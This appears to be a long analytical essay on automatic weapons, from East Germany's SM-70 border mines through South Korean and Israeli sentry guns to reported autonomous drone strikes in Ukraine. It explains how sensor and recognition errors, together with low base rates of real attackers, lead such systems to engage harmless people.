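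On 24 July 1976 a man from Bochum, his six-year-old son and a Dutchman strayed across the border while watching East German troops at work. An officer arrested them at pistol point. Seewald relates that the East Germans questioned them for hours and let them return to West Germany that evening. A patrol could find out that the three had crossed by mistake, but a mine would have fired as soon as one of them touched its tripwire.

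In October 1983 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, announced the removal of the SM-70s. The last were gone by the end of 1984, and the buried mines by July 1985. Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was about to bind East Germany. One of its protocols prohibits directing mines against civilians, and diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons under the same convention. Money and reputation probably mattered too, since East Germany wanted West German credit and the devices were expensive and notorious.

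### Sentry guns in South Korea and around Gaza

Sentry guns replace the tripwire with cameras, a motor and a firearm. They detect people from a distance, which can leave time for a warning, or for a person to look at the picture and decide whether to fire. Most public information about them comes from manufacturers, who want to sell them, and armies, which want to reassure people about them, so the claims below deserve some caution.

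Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company, presented the SGR-A1 in 2006 for use along the Demilitarized Zone. It combines a machine gun with a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. Samsung said the software could distinguish people from animals and other objects. The system was designed to treat anyone in the restricted area as an enemy until shown otherwise, so it was not supposed to distinguish an enemy from a farmer by sight. At close range, reportedly about 10 metres, the gun could ask for a password and check the reply by voice recognition. If the person did not answer correctly, it could sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or shoot to kill.

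Accounts disagree on whether the gun could fire by itself. Press accounts from 2007 described an automatic mode that needed no human decision to fire, although a Samsung engineer said at the time that a person should make that decision. In 2010, when the army was testing the gun at the border, a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically on what it detected. The accounts may describe different versions, or one gun with a function that the army had switched off. The difference matters for a farmer's safety because the army could restore a disabled mode by changing a setting, whereas a gun without one would need new equipment or software to fire by itself.

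The Super aEgis II, from another South Korean company, DoDAAM, is a larger weapon with a heavy machine gun. It too uses ordinary and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder, and the company says it can find a human-sized target more than 2 kilometres away in darkness. That does not mean it can tell people from animals, since a deer or a large boar is close in size to a crouching person. A loudspeaker can order an intruder to turn back or face fire. The password here is for the operator, who must enter it to unlock the gun and then give permission to shoot.

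A DoDAAM engineer said in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for the safeguards. The company had already sold the gun to users in the Gulf, including at air bases. It is encouraging that the buyers wanted a person to approve each shot, but the company could presumably leave the safeguards out for other customers.

Israel began placing remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence in about 2008. The state-owned arms company Rafael makes the system, Sentry Tech, which soldiers call "sees-shoots". The guns stand in armoured turrets on concrete towers. Cameras and other border sensors send pictures and alerts to a control room, where a soldier studies the figure on the screen, gets a commander's approval and fires with a joystick. The soldier is therefore responsible for telling a shepherd from a militant, or a person from a dog, and for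 giving any warning.

Before the guns went into service, reports described army plans for automated kill zones and for removing the operator once commanders had grown comfortable with the system. The army has said publicly that a person approves the fire. By 2010, Israeli press reports said that operators had shot dozens of people, whom the army regarded as militants. By that account, a person decided to fire while relying on a machine's display, so the shootings are not evidence about autonomous weapons, though they may have been wrong for other reasons.

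The arrangement also depends on a working link between the tower and the control room. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to drop explosives on the guns and on communication masts before its fighters crossed the fence. After such an attack, an army might reasonably want guns that keep firing when the link fails. This is probably the most serious military argument for an automatic mode, but that mode would remove the operator when frightened civilians are most likely to be running about.

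### Why a clean record would prove little

If a sentry gun has no published accidents, it may work well, or the army may not have reported its accidents. The gun may also have rarely or never fired without an operator's approval, and so had little or no opportunity to make a mistake on its own. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how many hours the gun spent in automatic mode and how many farmers, patrols and deer passed it in that time.

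East Germany denied that the SM-70 existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German prisoner living in the West, took one off the border fence to prove the mine was real, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, from the archive of the East German secret police. A secret police unit shot him dead on 30 April when he came back for another.

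Hertle and Sälter write that the regime also hid deaths at the border, in some cases even from the victims' families. West Germany had run an office since 1961 to collect evidence of violence there, but around 1990 West Germans knew of only about 200 deaths, including falls and drownings. After the East German state collapsed, prosecutors with access to its files counted 270 deaths from violence alone.

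The comparison is limited because South Korea and Israel are democracies with courts and a press. But their border zones are closed to most reporters, and details of how the guns work are secret. A deer shot at night in the Demilitarized Zone might never appear in any document outside the unit that found it. Unlike tripwires, sentry guns have cameras that can record what happened. If armies kept the recordings, along with the mode the gun was in, and let independent investigators see them, a lack of reported accidents would be much stronger evidence that none had occurred.

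### What a spoken challenge adds

In July 1976 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, argued that the SM-70 was worse than the order to shoot people who tried to escape. Seewald reports that his reason was that the device's victim could not break off the attempt, as someone facing a patrol could. A gun with a loudspeaker partly meets this objection. Someone who has wandered into a closed zone by mistake can hear the warning and turn back, and a friendly soldier can give the password. This is an improvement over a tripwire, and the defender loses only a few seconds and the element of surprise.

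A commander may also be tempted to switch the challenge off because of those seconds. An attacker who hears it learns where the gun is and that it has detected him, and he may turn back and try elsewhere.

A challenge helps distinguish harmless people from attackers only if the two groups respond differently. As with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, a correct reply is much stronger evidence that someone is harmless than silence is that they are an attacker.

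A deaf person may not hear the challenge. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 5 per cent of the world's people need treatment or other help for hearing loss, and the share is much higher among older people, who do much of the farming in rural South Korea. Flashing lights would help some of them, but lights without words wouldn't show them which way to go.

Foreigners may not understand a recorded warning. Many of the Chinese crews who fish near the Northern Limit Line understand little Korean, and the migrants crossing the Red Sea speak several languages. Warnings in more languages take longer to play, and the gun must not fire until all of them have played if each is to be useful.

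At sea, engine noise, wind and a few hundred metres of distance can make the gun's spoken challenge inaudible, even over a powerful loudspeaker. A crew asleep below deck won't hear it even in calm weather. The password check was designed for a range of about 10 metres, but the cameras on such guns can detect a person much farther away. A gun set to fire at long range may therefore shoot intruders before they are close enough to be asked for the password.

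Some people who understand the challenge still cannot answer it correctly. The North Korean soldier who knocked on a barracks door in 2012 would have known the language but not the password. According to some accounts, the SGR-A1 recognises raised arms as surrender, which could have saved him if he had known to raise them and the camera had seen them. A South Korean soldier returning from patrol might know only yesterday's password, or might be too cold or out of breath for the voice recognition to work. Human sentries face these problems too, but they can ask a second question.

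Animals cannot answer a spoken warning. A loud voice may frighten a deer away from the gun, but it may also make the deer bolt along the fence. If the software has mistaken the deer for a person, it then appears to be a fast-moving intruder who has ignored a warning.

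## How sensors and recognition software mistake people, boats and animals

Cameras and radars give a sentry gun far more information than a pressure plate gives a mine, but the gun's software can only use what those sensors record. A deer and a crouching farmer are easy to tell apart up close, but in a thermal image taken from 2 kilometres away, both may be smudges a few pixels across. Some mistakes come from the sensor or the software, and others would happen even if both worked perfectly.

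### Too little detail at range

In 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, published a method for estimating how much detail an observer needs to make out a target. He had people look at scale models of military targets through night-vision equipment, and compared the results with how well they could distinguish patterns of light and dark bars. One light bar and one dark bar make a cycle. The more cycles an observer can distinguish across an object's narrowest dimension, the more detail the image contains.

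The Johnson criteria give the number of cycles observers need to succeed at each task about half the time. Detecting that something is there takes about 1 cycle. Recognising what kind of thing it is, such as a tank rather than a truck, takes about 4, and identifying the model takes about 6.4. Identifying an object in this sense doesn't include knowing whose it is, as it does in the kill chain.

A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle. The range R at which an object of width W fills N cycles is therefore:

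R = W / (2 × N × a)

Here a is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres at 1 kilometre, a is 0.0001. For a person half a metre wide, the formula then gives 2,500 metres for detection, 625 metres for recognition and about 390 metres for identification.

Between 625 and 2,500 metres, an observer will often know that something is there without being able to tell whether it is a person. DoDAAM's claim that its gun can find a human-sized target more than 2 kilometres away could be true, and a farmer at that distance could still be misidentified. The 625-metre range allows for failure half the time. To succeed about 95 per cent of the time, an observer needs roughly twice as many cycles, which cuts the recognition range to about 310 metres.

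Haze, heat shimmer and poor contrast shorten these ranges further. Johnson measured his thresholds on people, so they need not apply to software, which may detect patterns that people miss. But an object that covers only a few pixels gives it little information. The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) gives the usual definition of a small infrared target as under 9 by 9 pixels, and describes such targets as having limited shape. Nine pixels make four and a half cycles, which is close to Johnson's threshold for recognition.

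### When different things give similar readings

A thermal camera records heat radiation rather than colour. On a cold morning, a farmer crouching in a thick coat shows up mainly as a warm face and hands, because the outside of the coat is close to the temperature of the air. A deer's winter coat has much the same effect. People and animals can then both appear as irregular warm patches about a metre high. Movement may not always distinguish them, because a grazing deer and a farmer pulling weeds may each stay in one place for minutes.

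Thermal contrast can disappear for a while around dawn and dusk, when the ground warms or cools past the surface temperature of whatever is standing on it. Engineers call this thermal crossover. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found that software missed drones most often during thermal crossover, against cluttered urban backgrounds, and when the targets were very small. They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detection programs, on public thermal datasets. Their best configuration missed more than 40 per cent of the drones.

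Failing to detect a drone is different from firing on the wrong target, and a complete weapon could use tracking to fill some of the gaps between images. But a gun guarding a fence at dawn has to work in the same poor contrast, and a farmer is harder to tell from a deer when only half visible.

On radar, a small drone and a bird can be similar in size, speed and strength of echo. Micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo, can separate them because spinning rotors and flapping wings produce different patterns. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) combined micro-Doppler with a range profile, which records how the echo's strength varies along the radar's line of sight. They trained and tested their software on simulated echoes from six types of drone and nine types of bird.

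When the software used the range profile alone, it classed 17 per cent of seagull samples and 38 per cent of owl samples as drones. When it also used a second kind of measurement, it classed at most 1.4 per cent of the samples from any bird species as drones. Even 1 per cent could mean many false alarms at a site where birds vastly outnumber drones. Real echoes would probably be harder to classify than the simulated ones. Each simulated flight produced 66 noisy copies, and if copies of one flight were used in both training and testing, the test was easier than it appears to be.

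Radar can confuse small boats with waves, because a wooden or fibreglass skiff low in the water returns a weak echo, as does the face of a steep wave. Radar software commonly ignores echoes below a threshold that depends on the surrounding sea. The skiff may appear on one sweep and vanish for the next three if the threshold is high, but a low threshold causes the software to register waves as contacts. The software may also join an echo from the skiff to echoes from nearby waves, making a drifting boat appear to race towards the harbour.

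During the 1982 Falklands War, British warships hunting Argentine submarines reportedly attacked whales, and an account attributed to a crew member of the frigate HMS Brilliant describes torpedoes hitting them. Like a submarine, a large whale can return a solid echo, move at a few knots and change depth. People operated the sonar and decided to fire, so this is not evidence about autonomous weapons. The crews also had good reason to be nervous, since the Argentine submarine San Luis attacked British ships and escaped. But software working only from the same echoes would have had no extra information to tell whales from submarines.

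### Swapped and merged tracks

Tracking software predicts where each contact should be on the next radar sweep and looks for an echo near that point. This works well when boats are far apart. But a radar beam one degree wide is about 175 metres across at 10 kilometres, so two boats side by side within that width may return a single echo, and the software may merge their tracks.

Suppose a suspect boat that has just ignored three warnings from a patrol boat passes so close to a fishing boat that radar shows them as one echo. When they separate, two echoes appear, and the software has to assign the suspect's history to one of them. If it chooses wrongly, the fishing boat is recorded as having ignored the warnings. The operator may not notice the error, because every later measurement of the fishing boat's position and speed may be accurate. Air defence crews face a related danger when an identification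 reply is attached to the wrong aircraft.

Cameras can make the same mistake on land if a shepherd and a militant pass behind the same wall. Higher resolution might not prevent it, because neither person is visible behind the wall. A safer design would record that the tracks had merged and treat both histories as doubtful until a new observation showed which was which. The drawback is that a real attacker could cast doubt on its own suspicious history by passing close to a fishing boat.

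### Conditions missing from the training data

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and its performance can fall sharply on things that differ only slightly from them. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *YOLOatr*, using US Army thermal images of four vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and an SUV, driving in circles in a desert. They trained the software on images taken from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. It scored 99.6 per cent on other images from those distances, but only 37.7 per cent on images from 3 kilometres.

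The score is mean average precision, which combines how many of the objects the software found with how many of its labels were right. The first figure is probably too high, since the test images appear to have come from the same one-minute videos as the training images. Moving from 2.5 to 3 kilometres removes only about a sixth of the detail across a vehicle, which seems too little to explain the whole fall. The unfamiliar size of the vehicles and the different background probably contributed too.

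At the longer distance, the software scored lowest on the pickup, at 16.3 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the tank. Only about 28 per cent of the objects it labelled as pickups were pickups. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank was easier to recognise because it was larger and had a stronger heat signature. Poor recognition of pickups is a problem for a weapon because farmers drive them, and so do many armed groups.

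Luo and colleagues also retrained their software on only two small four-rotor drones, crows and eagles, then tested it on all fifteen types to measure the effect of leaving types out of the training data.

| Type in the test | Error | All types in training | Two drones, crow and eagle in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | Classed as a drone | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| Seagull | Classed as a drone | 0.6% | 10.6% |
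| Pigeon | Classed as a drone | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Six-rotor drone | Classed as a bird | 0.4% | 33.2% |
| Ehang eight-rotor aircraft | Classed as a bird | 0.2% | 95.5% |

The errors rose unevenly. Pigeons presumably looked enough like the crows or eagles, but kingfishers did not, which would have been hard to predict. When the researchers added kingfishers and two more kinds of drone to the training data, the error for kingfishers fell to 1.2 per cent, but the software still classed 6.2 per cent of seagull samples as drones. Anyone deploying a gun on a new coast would therefore need to know which birds live there and whether the training data included them.

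Newer software may not help much. In the drone tests by Lenhard and colleagues, the choice of training data affected performance more than the software's version or size did. They also warn that many public thermal videos have timestamps or crosshairs printed over the image. Software can learn to rely on these marks instead of the drone, and then fail on a camera that doesn't add them.

Testing can reveal some of these errors in time. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article on a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, recounts a demonstration in October 2020 at which an executive boasted that a targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who know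 that a camera confuses people with trees can watch for that error, but not for one that never came up in testing, such as an infrared sensor taking a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people.

### No category for a fisherman

Many classifiers have to put every contact into one of the classes they learned. Suppose the harbour gun's software has three: attack craft, patrol boat and merchant ship. It calculates a raw score for each class and turns the scores into percentages. The usual formula, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these results.

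Recognition software gives a fishing boat scores of 2.0 for attack craft, 0.5 for patrol boat and 0.1 for merchant ship, which its formula converts to 73, 16 and 11 per cent. If another boat resembles all three classes much less, and each of its scores is 5 lower, the percentages are the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The 73 per cent means only that attack craft was the best match of the three, though an operator might well read it as strong evidence of an attack.

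In the radar tests, the software had been trained only on small drones and birds, so it had to classify the Ehang, a passenger aircraft with eight rotors, as one or the other. It nearly always chose bird. A gun set to ignore birds would not have fired on the aircraft. With different training data, the software could easily have classified it as a small drone, and the gun might have fired.

Recognition software can also mistake a person for an animal. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that look for birds of prey near wind turbines so that the turbines can be shut down. The classifier took 1.1 per cent of other objects for birds. Images of paragliders from an airfield near the test site raised the error rate significantly, because a paraglider's silhouette looks like a bird's from some angles. Stopping a turbine for a paraglider wastes a little electricity, but a weapon that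 made a similar mistake could kill someone.

Adding a class for fishing boats would prevent some accidents. But "fisherman" describes what a person is doing, and the same boat can carry nets one week and explosives the next. Designers can also have the software label an object "unknown" when all its raw scores are low. This helps only if the gun does not fire at objects labelled "unknown", and the software will still mislabel unfamiliar objects that score highly.

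### Behaviour and protected status

Officers often add behaviour to the target profile because shape alone doesn't show who is hostile. The harbour gun might treat a boat as an attacker if it travels faster than 20 knots, heads for the entrance and doesn't answer the radio. But a storm could cause all three signs by making a fishing boat hurry straight towards shelter and drowning out its radio. A system that counted each sign as independent evidence of an attack would then become far too confident.

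A storm would affect every boat, so checking whether the rest of the fishing fleet is also heading in might be more useful than taking more measurements of the same boat. Software will make this check only if somebody foresaw the need for it, whereas an officer might think of it without instructions.

Some reasons not to fire show up faintly or not at all in sensor data. In a thermal image, a white flag at air temperature looks like any other cloth, and a red cross painted on the side of an ambulance may be invisible. A wounded soldier lying still can look like a sniper. Medics may carry rifles to protect themselves and their patients, so software that classifies anyone with a rifle as a fighter will sometimes misidentify them.

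Designers could train software to recognise raised arms, but a soldier with a broken arm might raise only one, and a drone directly overhead might not record the gesture clearly. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, used gestures to plead with the operators of a Ukrainian drone. They understood him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he survived. The operators had to interpret a request they had not planned for and find a way to answer it.

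### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

There is little public evidence of recognition errors by weapons that choose their own targets. The best-known case from Ukraine, the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026, may not have involved one. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, reports that operators sent the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drone missed and hit an apartment building. The explosion fatally injured three people who had taken shelter nearby: Tetiana Bubynets, a student aged 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

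According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Ukrainian officials and specialists who concluded that the drone chose its own target had examined wreckage from it and from others of the same type that had struck the city. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of those in the group was transmitting. The officials said the minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could read its code and the terrain images it used for navigation. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

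The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without one could be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, because a drone that only follows a route doesn't need to recognise propane tanks, which the experts believe were among this drone's targets. Still, the code doesn't prove that the software had selected a tank by the time the drone hit the wall.

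Outsiders also cannot verify part of the account. The Times reporters saw two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the module they photographed was its product, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how people see the strike. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of its kind, but Rzeczpospolita reports that her judgement depends on the findings being correct.

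If they are correct, the drone most likely missed its target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone exploded near the civilians after failing to clear a building. The software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and then failed to steer around an obstacle. It may also have mistaken something on the building for a tank, or the drone may have hit the wall before the software selected anything. The camera's final images, and the software's label for each object in them, might show which of these happened, but nobody has published them.

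A strike that misses a correct target is not an accidental engagement, so this one should not be counted as a misidentification. Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This fairly describes how much they had left to the software, but it doesn't explain why the drone hit the wall, since piloted drones hit apartment buildings too. But without a radio link, nobody could have called off the attack after noticing the building or the people beside it.

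### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test in which drones treated whatever they found in a selected area as a target. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had searched part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator" mode. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and that "Everything it sees will be killed".

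Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes before they began to operate fully autonomously. No video of the attack exists. Piloted drones surveyed the site afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy said the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to Glavnoe's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, a Ukrainian unit carried out the test and Kokhanovskyy was not there.

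The evidence is therefore second-hand and comes from someone who makes drones. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy called it a one-off test that nobody had extended. The account is plausible because the necessary technology existed, but it is much less well supported than the one from Zaporizhzhia.

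If the account is accurate, the drones didn't need to distinguish a soldier from a medic or a farmer. The people who chose the area had already decided that anyone there was an enemy, the same reasoning used to set a closed zone around a harbour. A Russian soldier trying to surrender would also have matched the target profile, though operators had used a drone to accept a surrender near Bakhmut the year before.

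The test area may have been chosen carefully. A few hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, but Kokhanovskyy's account doesn't establish how close the drones came to them. Finding only soldiers and a truck afterwards would suggest that no civilians died in that test, but it would not show that the drones could have recognised a civilian, because the test did not require them to.

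## Why most alarms can be false when real attackers are rare

A gun whose software mistakes only 1 per cent of fishing boats for attack craft may still fire mostly on fishing boats, because a working harbour may see hundreds of harmless contacts for every attacker. The share of its targets that are harmless depends on this ratio as well as on how good the recognition software is.

### From error rates to wrong engagements

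Suppose that fishing boats pass through the area covered by the harbour gun 20,000 times a year, and attack craft 100 times. The base rate, which is the share of passes made by attack craft, is then 100 in 20,100, or one in 201. The gun fires automatically whenever its software classes a contact as hostile. The software does this for 99 per cent of attack craft (the detection rate) and 1 per cent of fishing boats (the false alarm rate).

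Over a year the gun engages 99 attackers and 200 fishing boats. About two thirds of its 299 engagements are therefore wrong.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working back from an observation to the probability of each possible cause. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share W of engagements that hit the wrong contact is:

W = f × (1 − b) / (f × (1 − b) + d × b)

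The numerator is the proportion of all passes that are harmless and set off the gun. The denominator is that proportion plus the proportion that are hostile and set it off.

f and W are easy to confuse. f is the share of fishing boats that set off the gun, here 1 per cent, and W is the share of boats setting off the gun that are fishing boats, here 67 per cent. A manufacturer can measure f on a test range, but nobody can calculate W without knowing the base rate where the gun will be installed.

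Software that watches computer networks for intruders has the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. In the harbour, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high. Cutting it to 0.1 per cent would spare 180 boats and reduce the share of alarms that are false to about 17 per cent, whereas perfect detection would stop one more attacker a year and spare no fishermen. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there was still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

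### Checkpoints and suspected drug boats

Soldiers at checkpoints face similar odds, because nearly everyone who drives towards them is an ordinary traveller. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) used secret US military logs to count 681 civilians and 120 insurgents killed at checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. In Afghanistan, American and NATO troops killed 30 people and wounded 80 in such shootings between the summer of 2009 and March 2010. Military officials told Oppel (2010) that none of the victims had been a danger to the troops. According to Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded those troops, said that to his knowledge none of the vehicles had contained a suicide bomb or weapons.

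People made all these decisions, so the figures are not evidence about autonomous weapons. They don't give a false alarm rate either, because nobody counted the cars that passed without trouble. They may also make the soldiers' judgement look worse than it was, since a bomber who reached the checkpoint and blew himself up would not be among the people they shot. But the rarity of real attackers probably explains much of the imbalance.

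Suspicion is more often correct when the suspects have already been screened. From September 2024 to early October 2025, the US Coast Guard stopped 212 boats that it suspected of smuggling drugs and found no contraband on 41 of them, or 19 per cent. *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces the letter containing these figures. In an earlier report, the Coast Guard said that it had found no drugs in 27 per cent of boardings. In *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025), experts say that this rate might not apply to the US military's strikes on boats, for which the military could have had other intelligence.

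The Coast Guard presumably chose most of these boats because of intelligence or odd behaviour, which would make the base rate among them far higher than among all boats at sea. It used no lethal force against any of the 212, so when it was mistaken, the crews lost time and perhaps an engine, and the boarding teams discovered the mistake.

### How sure to be before firing

How certain the navy should be before the gun fires depends on how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, H the harm of a wrongful engagement and M the harm of a missed attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the better choice when:

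p > H / (H + M)

If the navy counts a wrongful engagement as ten times as bad as a missed attacker, firing is justified only when p, the probability that the target is an attacker, exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. After one alarm from this gun's software, p is 99 in 299, or about 33 per cent.

The gap looks even larger in terms of odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 200, and the navy needs odds of more than 10 to 1. It therefore needs evidence that an attacker is more than 2,000 times as likely as a fishing boat to produce. An attacker is only 99 times as likely to set off a single alarm, because 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of fishing boats do so.

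At the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.05 per cent, and confirming a rate that low takes thousands of test passes. Even then, the gun could fire on nearly ten fishing boats a year, the limit under a ten-to-one weighting if it also stops 99 attackers.

The calculation also requires the software's percentages to be accurate. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, in which some patients have a 40 per cent probability of disease but an overconfident model puts it at 23 per cent. Doctors should act at 33 per cent, so they would miss these patients even with the right threshold. The same distortion would turn an 80 per cent probability that a boat is hostile into 98 per cent, and the gun would fire when it should not.

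Designers often don't know the base rate or how bad each kind of error would be. *Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) calls the usual values "educated guesses" and notes that designers can set the required strength of evidence to 1 to 1. This assumes that half of all contacts are hostile and that a false alarm is as bad as a missed attack. At the harbour, a gun with this setting would fire as soon as the evidence slightly favoured an attack.

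### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the navy adds a second sensor of equal quality and lets the gun fire only when both classify a contact as hostile. If their errors are independent, the second sensor will wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the first one's 200 false alarms, so the gun will hit about 2 fishing boats a year. Two alarms together favour hostility by 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, which is well above what the navy needs. Requiring both alarms also means that one more attacker a year goes undetected.

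Now suppose half of the first sensor's errors have causes that produce the same error in the second. The second sensor then repeats 100 of the first one's 200 false alarms and errs on about one of the other 100. The gun hits about 101 fishing boats, and two alarms are only about 194 times as likely for an attacker as for a fishing boat.

The last column below counts a missed attacker as 1 and a wrongful engagement as 10.

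| Arrangement | Attackers engaged | Fishing boats engaged | Wrong share | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun switched off | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |
| One sensor | 99 | 200 | 67% | 2,001 |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 98 | 2 | 2% | 22 |
| Two sensors, half the errors shared | 98 | 101 | 51% | 1,012 |

By the navy's weighting, the gun with one sensor does about twenty times as much harm as having no gun. Adding a second sensor makes the gun worth having only if that sensor repeats no more than about 4 per cent of the first one's errors.

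That condition is hard to meet. A radar and a thermal camera avoid some shared errors because they measure different things. A wave can return a radar echo, for example, but it gives off no engine heat. But a fishing boat racing home ahead of a storm would resemble an attack craft on both sensors, because it really is small, warm and fast. If one company trained the software for both sensors on recordings from the same coast, both sets of recordings may lack the same types of boat. And if the tracking software has mixed up two boats, it will assign the evidence from both sensors to the wrong one.

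Human checks can also fail together. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recounts from the logs that in September 2008, American soldiers in a convoy in northern Iraq shouted and waved at an approaching pickup, showed their weapons and then fired warning shots. The driver was an elderly man with cataracts who apparently couldn't see the soldiers. When he realised that he was under fire, he tried to stop, but his brakes were poor, and the soldiers killed him. He apparently missed most of the warnings for the same reason, his poor eyesight, so his failure to respond to several of them was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

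Checking for many suspicious signs can also cause false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that checks each person for 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who shows at least 15 signs of any kind, it will flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocents. The harbour gun would have a small version of this problem if an alarm from either sensor were enough to make it fire, and it would then hit about 398 fishing boats a year.

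A list of the boats that left harbour that morning might help more than a third sensor on the breakwater. The list will contain errors, but a storm or an unusual hull is unlikely to cause them.

### Crises, repeated passes and disguised attackers

The base rate can change within days. Suppose war breaks out, hostile approaches rise to 1,000 a year and half the fishing passes stop. With one sensor, the gun now engages attackers at a rate of 990 a year and fishing boats at 100 a year. The odds that an alarm is for a hostile contact are 9.9 to 1, just short of the 10 to 1 that the navy requires. The same setting was indefensible in peacetime and will be again when the attacks stop. This assumes that fishing boats still look the same to the sensors, which they may not if frightened crews hurry home without lights.

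During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, but enemy missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriots also shot at two coalition aircraft in separate incidents, killing three crew members. The Board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could kill. The Army no longer uses Patriot's fully automatic mode because of past friendly fire, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

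The same boats make many of the 20,000 fishing passes. If 100 boats make 200 passes each, and every pass carries a separate 1 per cent risk, each boat has an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year. A gun that fired at every alarm would destroy about 87 boats, rather than 200, because a destroyed boat makes no more passes. But if the errors come from something permanent, such as one boat's unusual hull, that boat might set off the alarm every time and the other 99 never. The gun would then destroy only one boat, although the false alarm rate per pass would be the same.

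Fishermen may keep returning even when they know the danger. The government of Mozambique restricts fishing in Cabo Delgado province because of an armed conflict, but many fishermen still go to sea out of economic necessity, according to residents cited in Human Rights Watch's *Mozambique* (2026). Navy personnel reportedly fired on three fishing boats there on 15 March 2026, and a survivor's relative said that 13 fishermen died. ACLED, which tracks armed conflict, estimates that about 70 fishermen have died in similar incidents since 2024. People, not an autonomous weapon, decided to fire in the March incident, and misidentification may not explain the shooting, since residents said that the navy had questioned the fishermen moments earlier.

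The detection rate will fall below 99 per cent if attackers learn to imitate fishermen. If it falls to 50 per cent, the gun will engage 50 attackers and still hit 200 fishing boats, so 80 per cent of its engagements will be wrong. The navy could widen the target profile to catch the disguised boats. If this restores the detection rate to 99 per cent but raises the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, the gun will hit 1,000 fishing boats a year, and 91 per cent of its engagements will be wrong.

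### When a missed attacker could sink a ship

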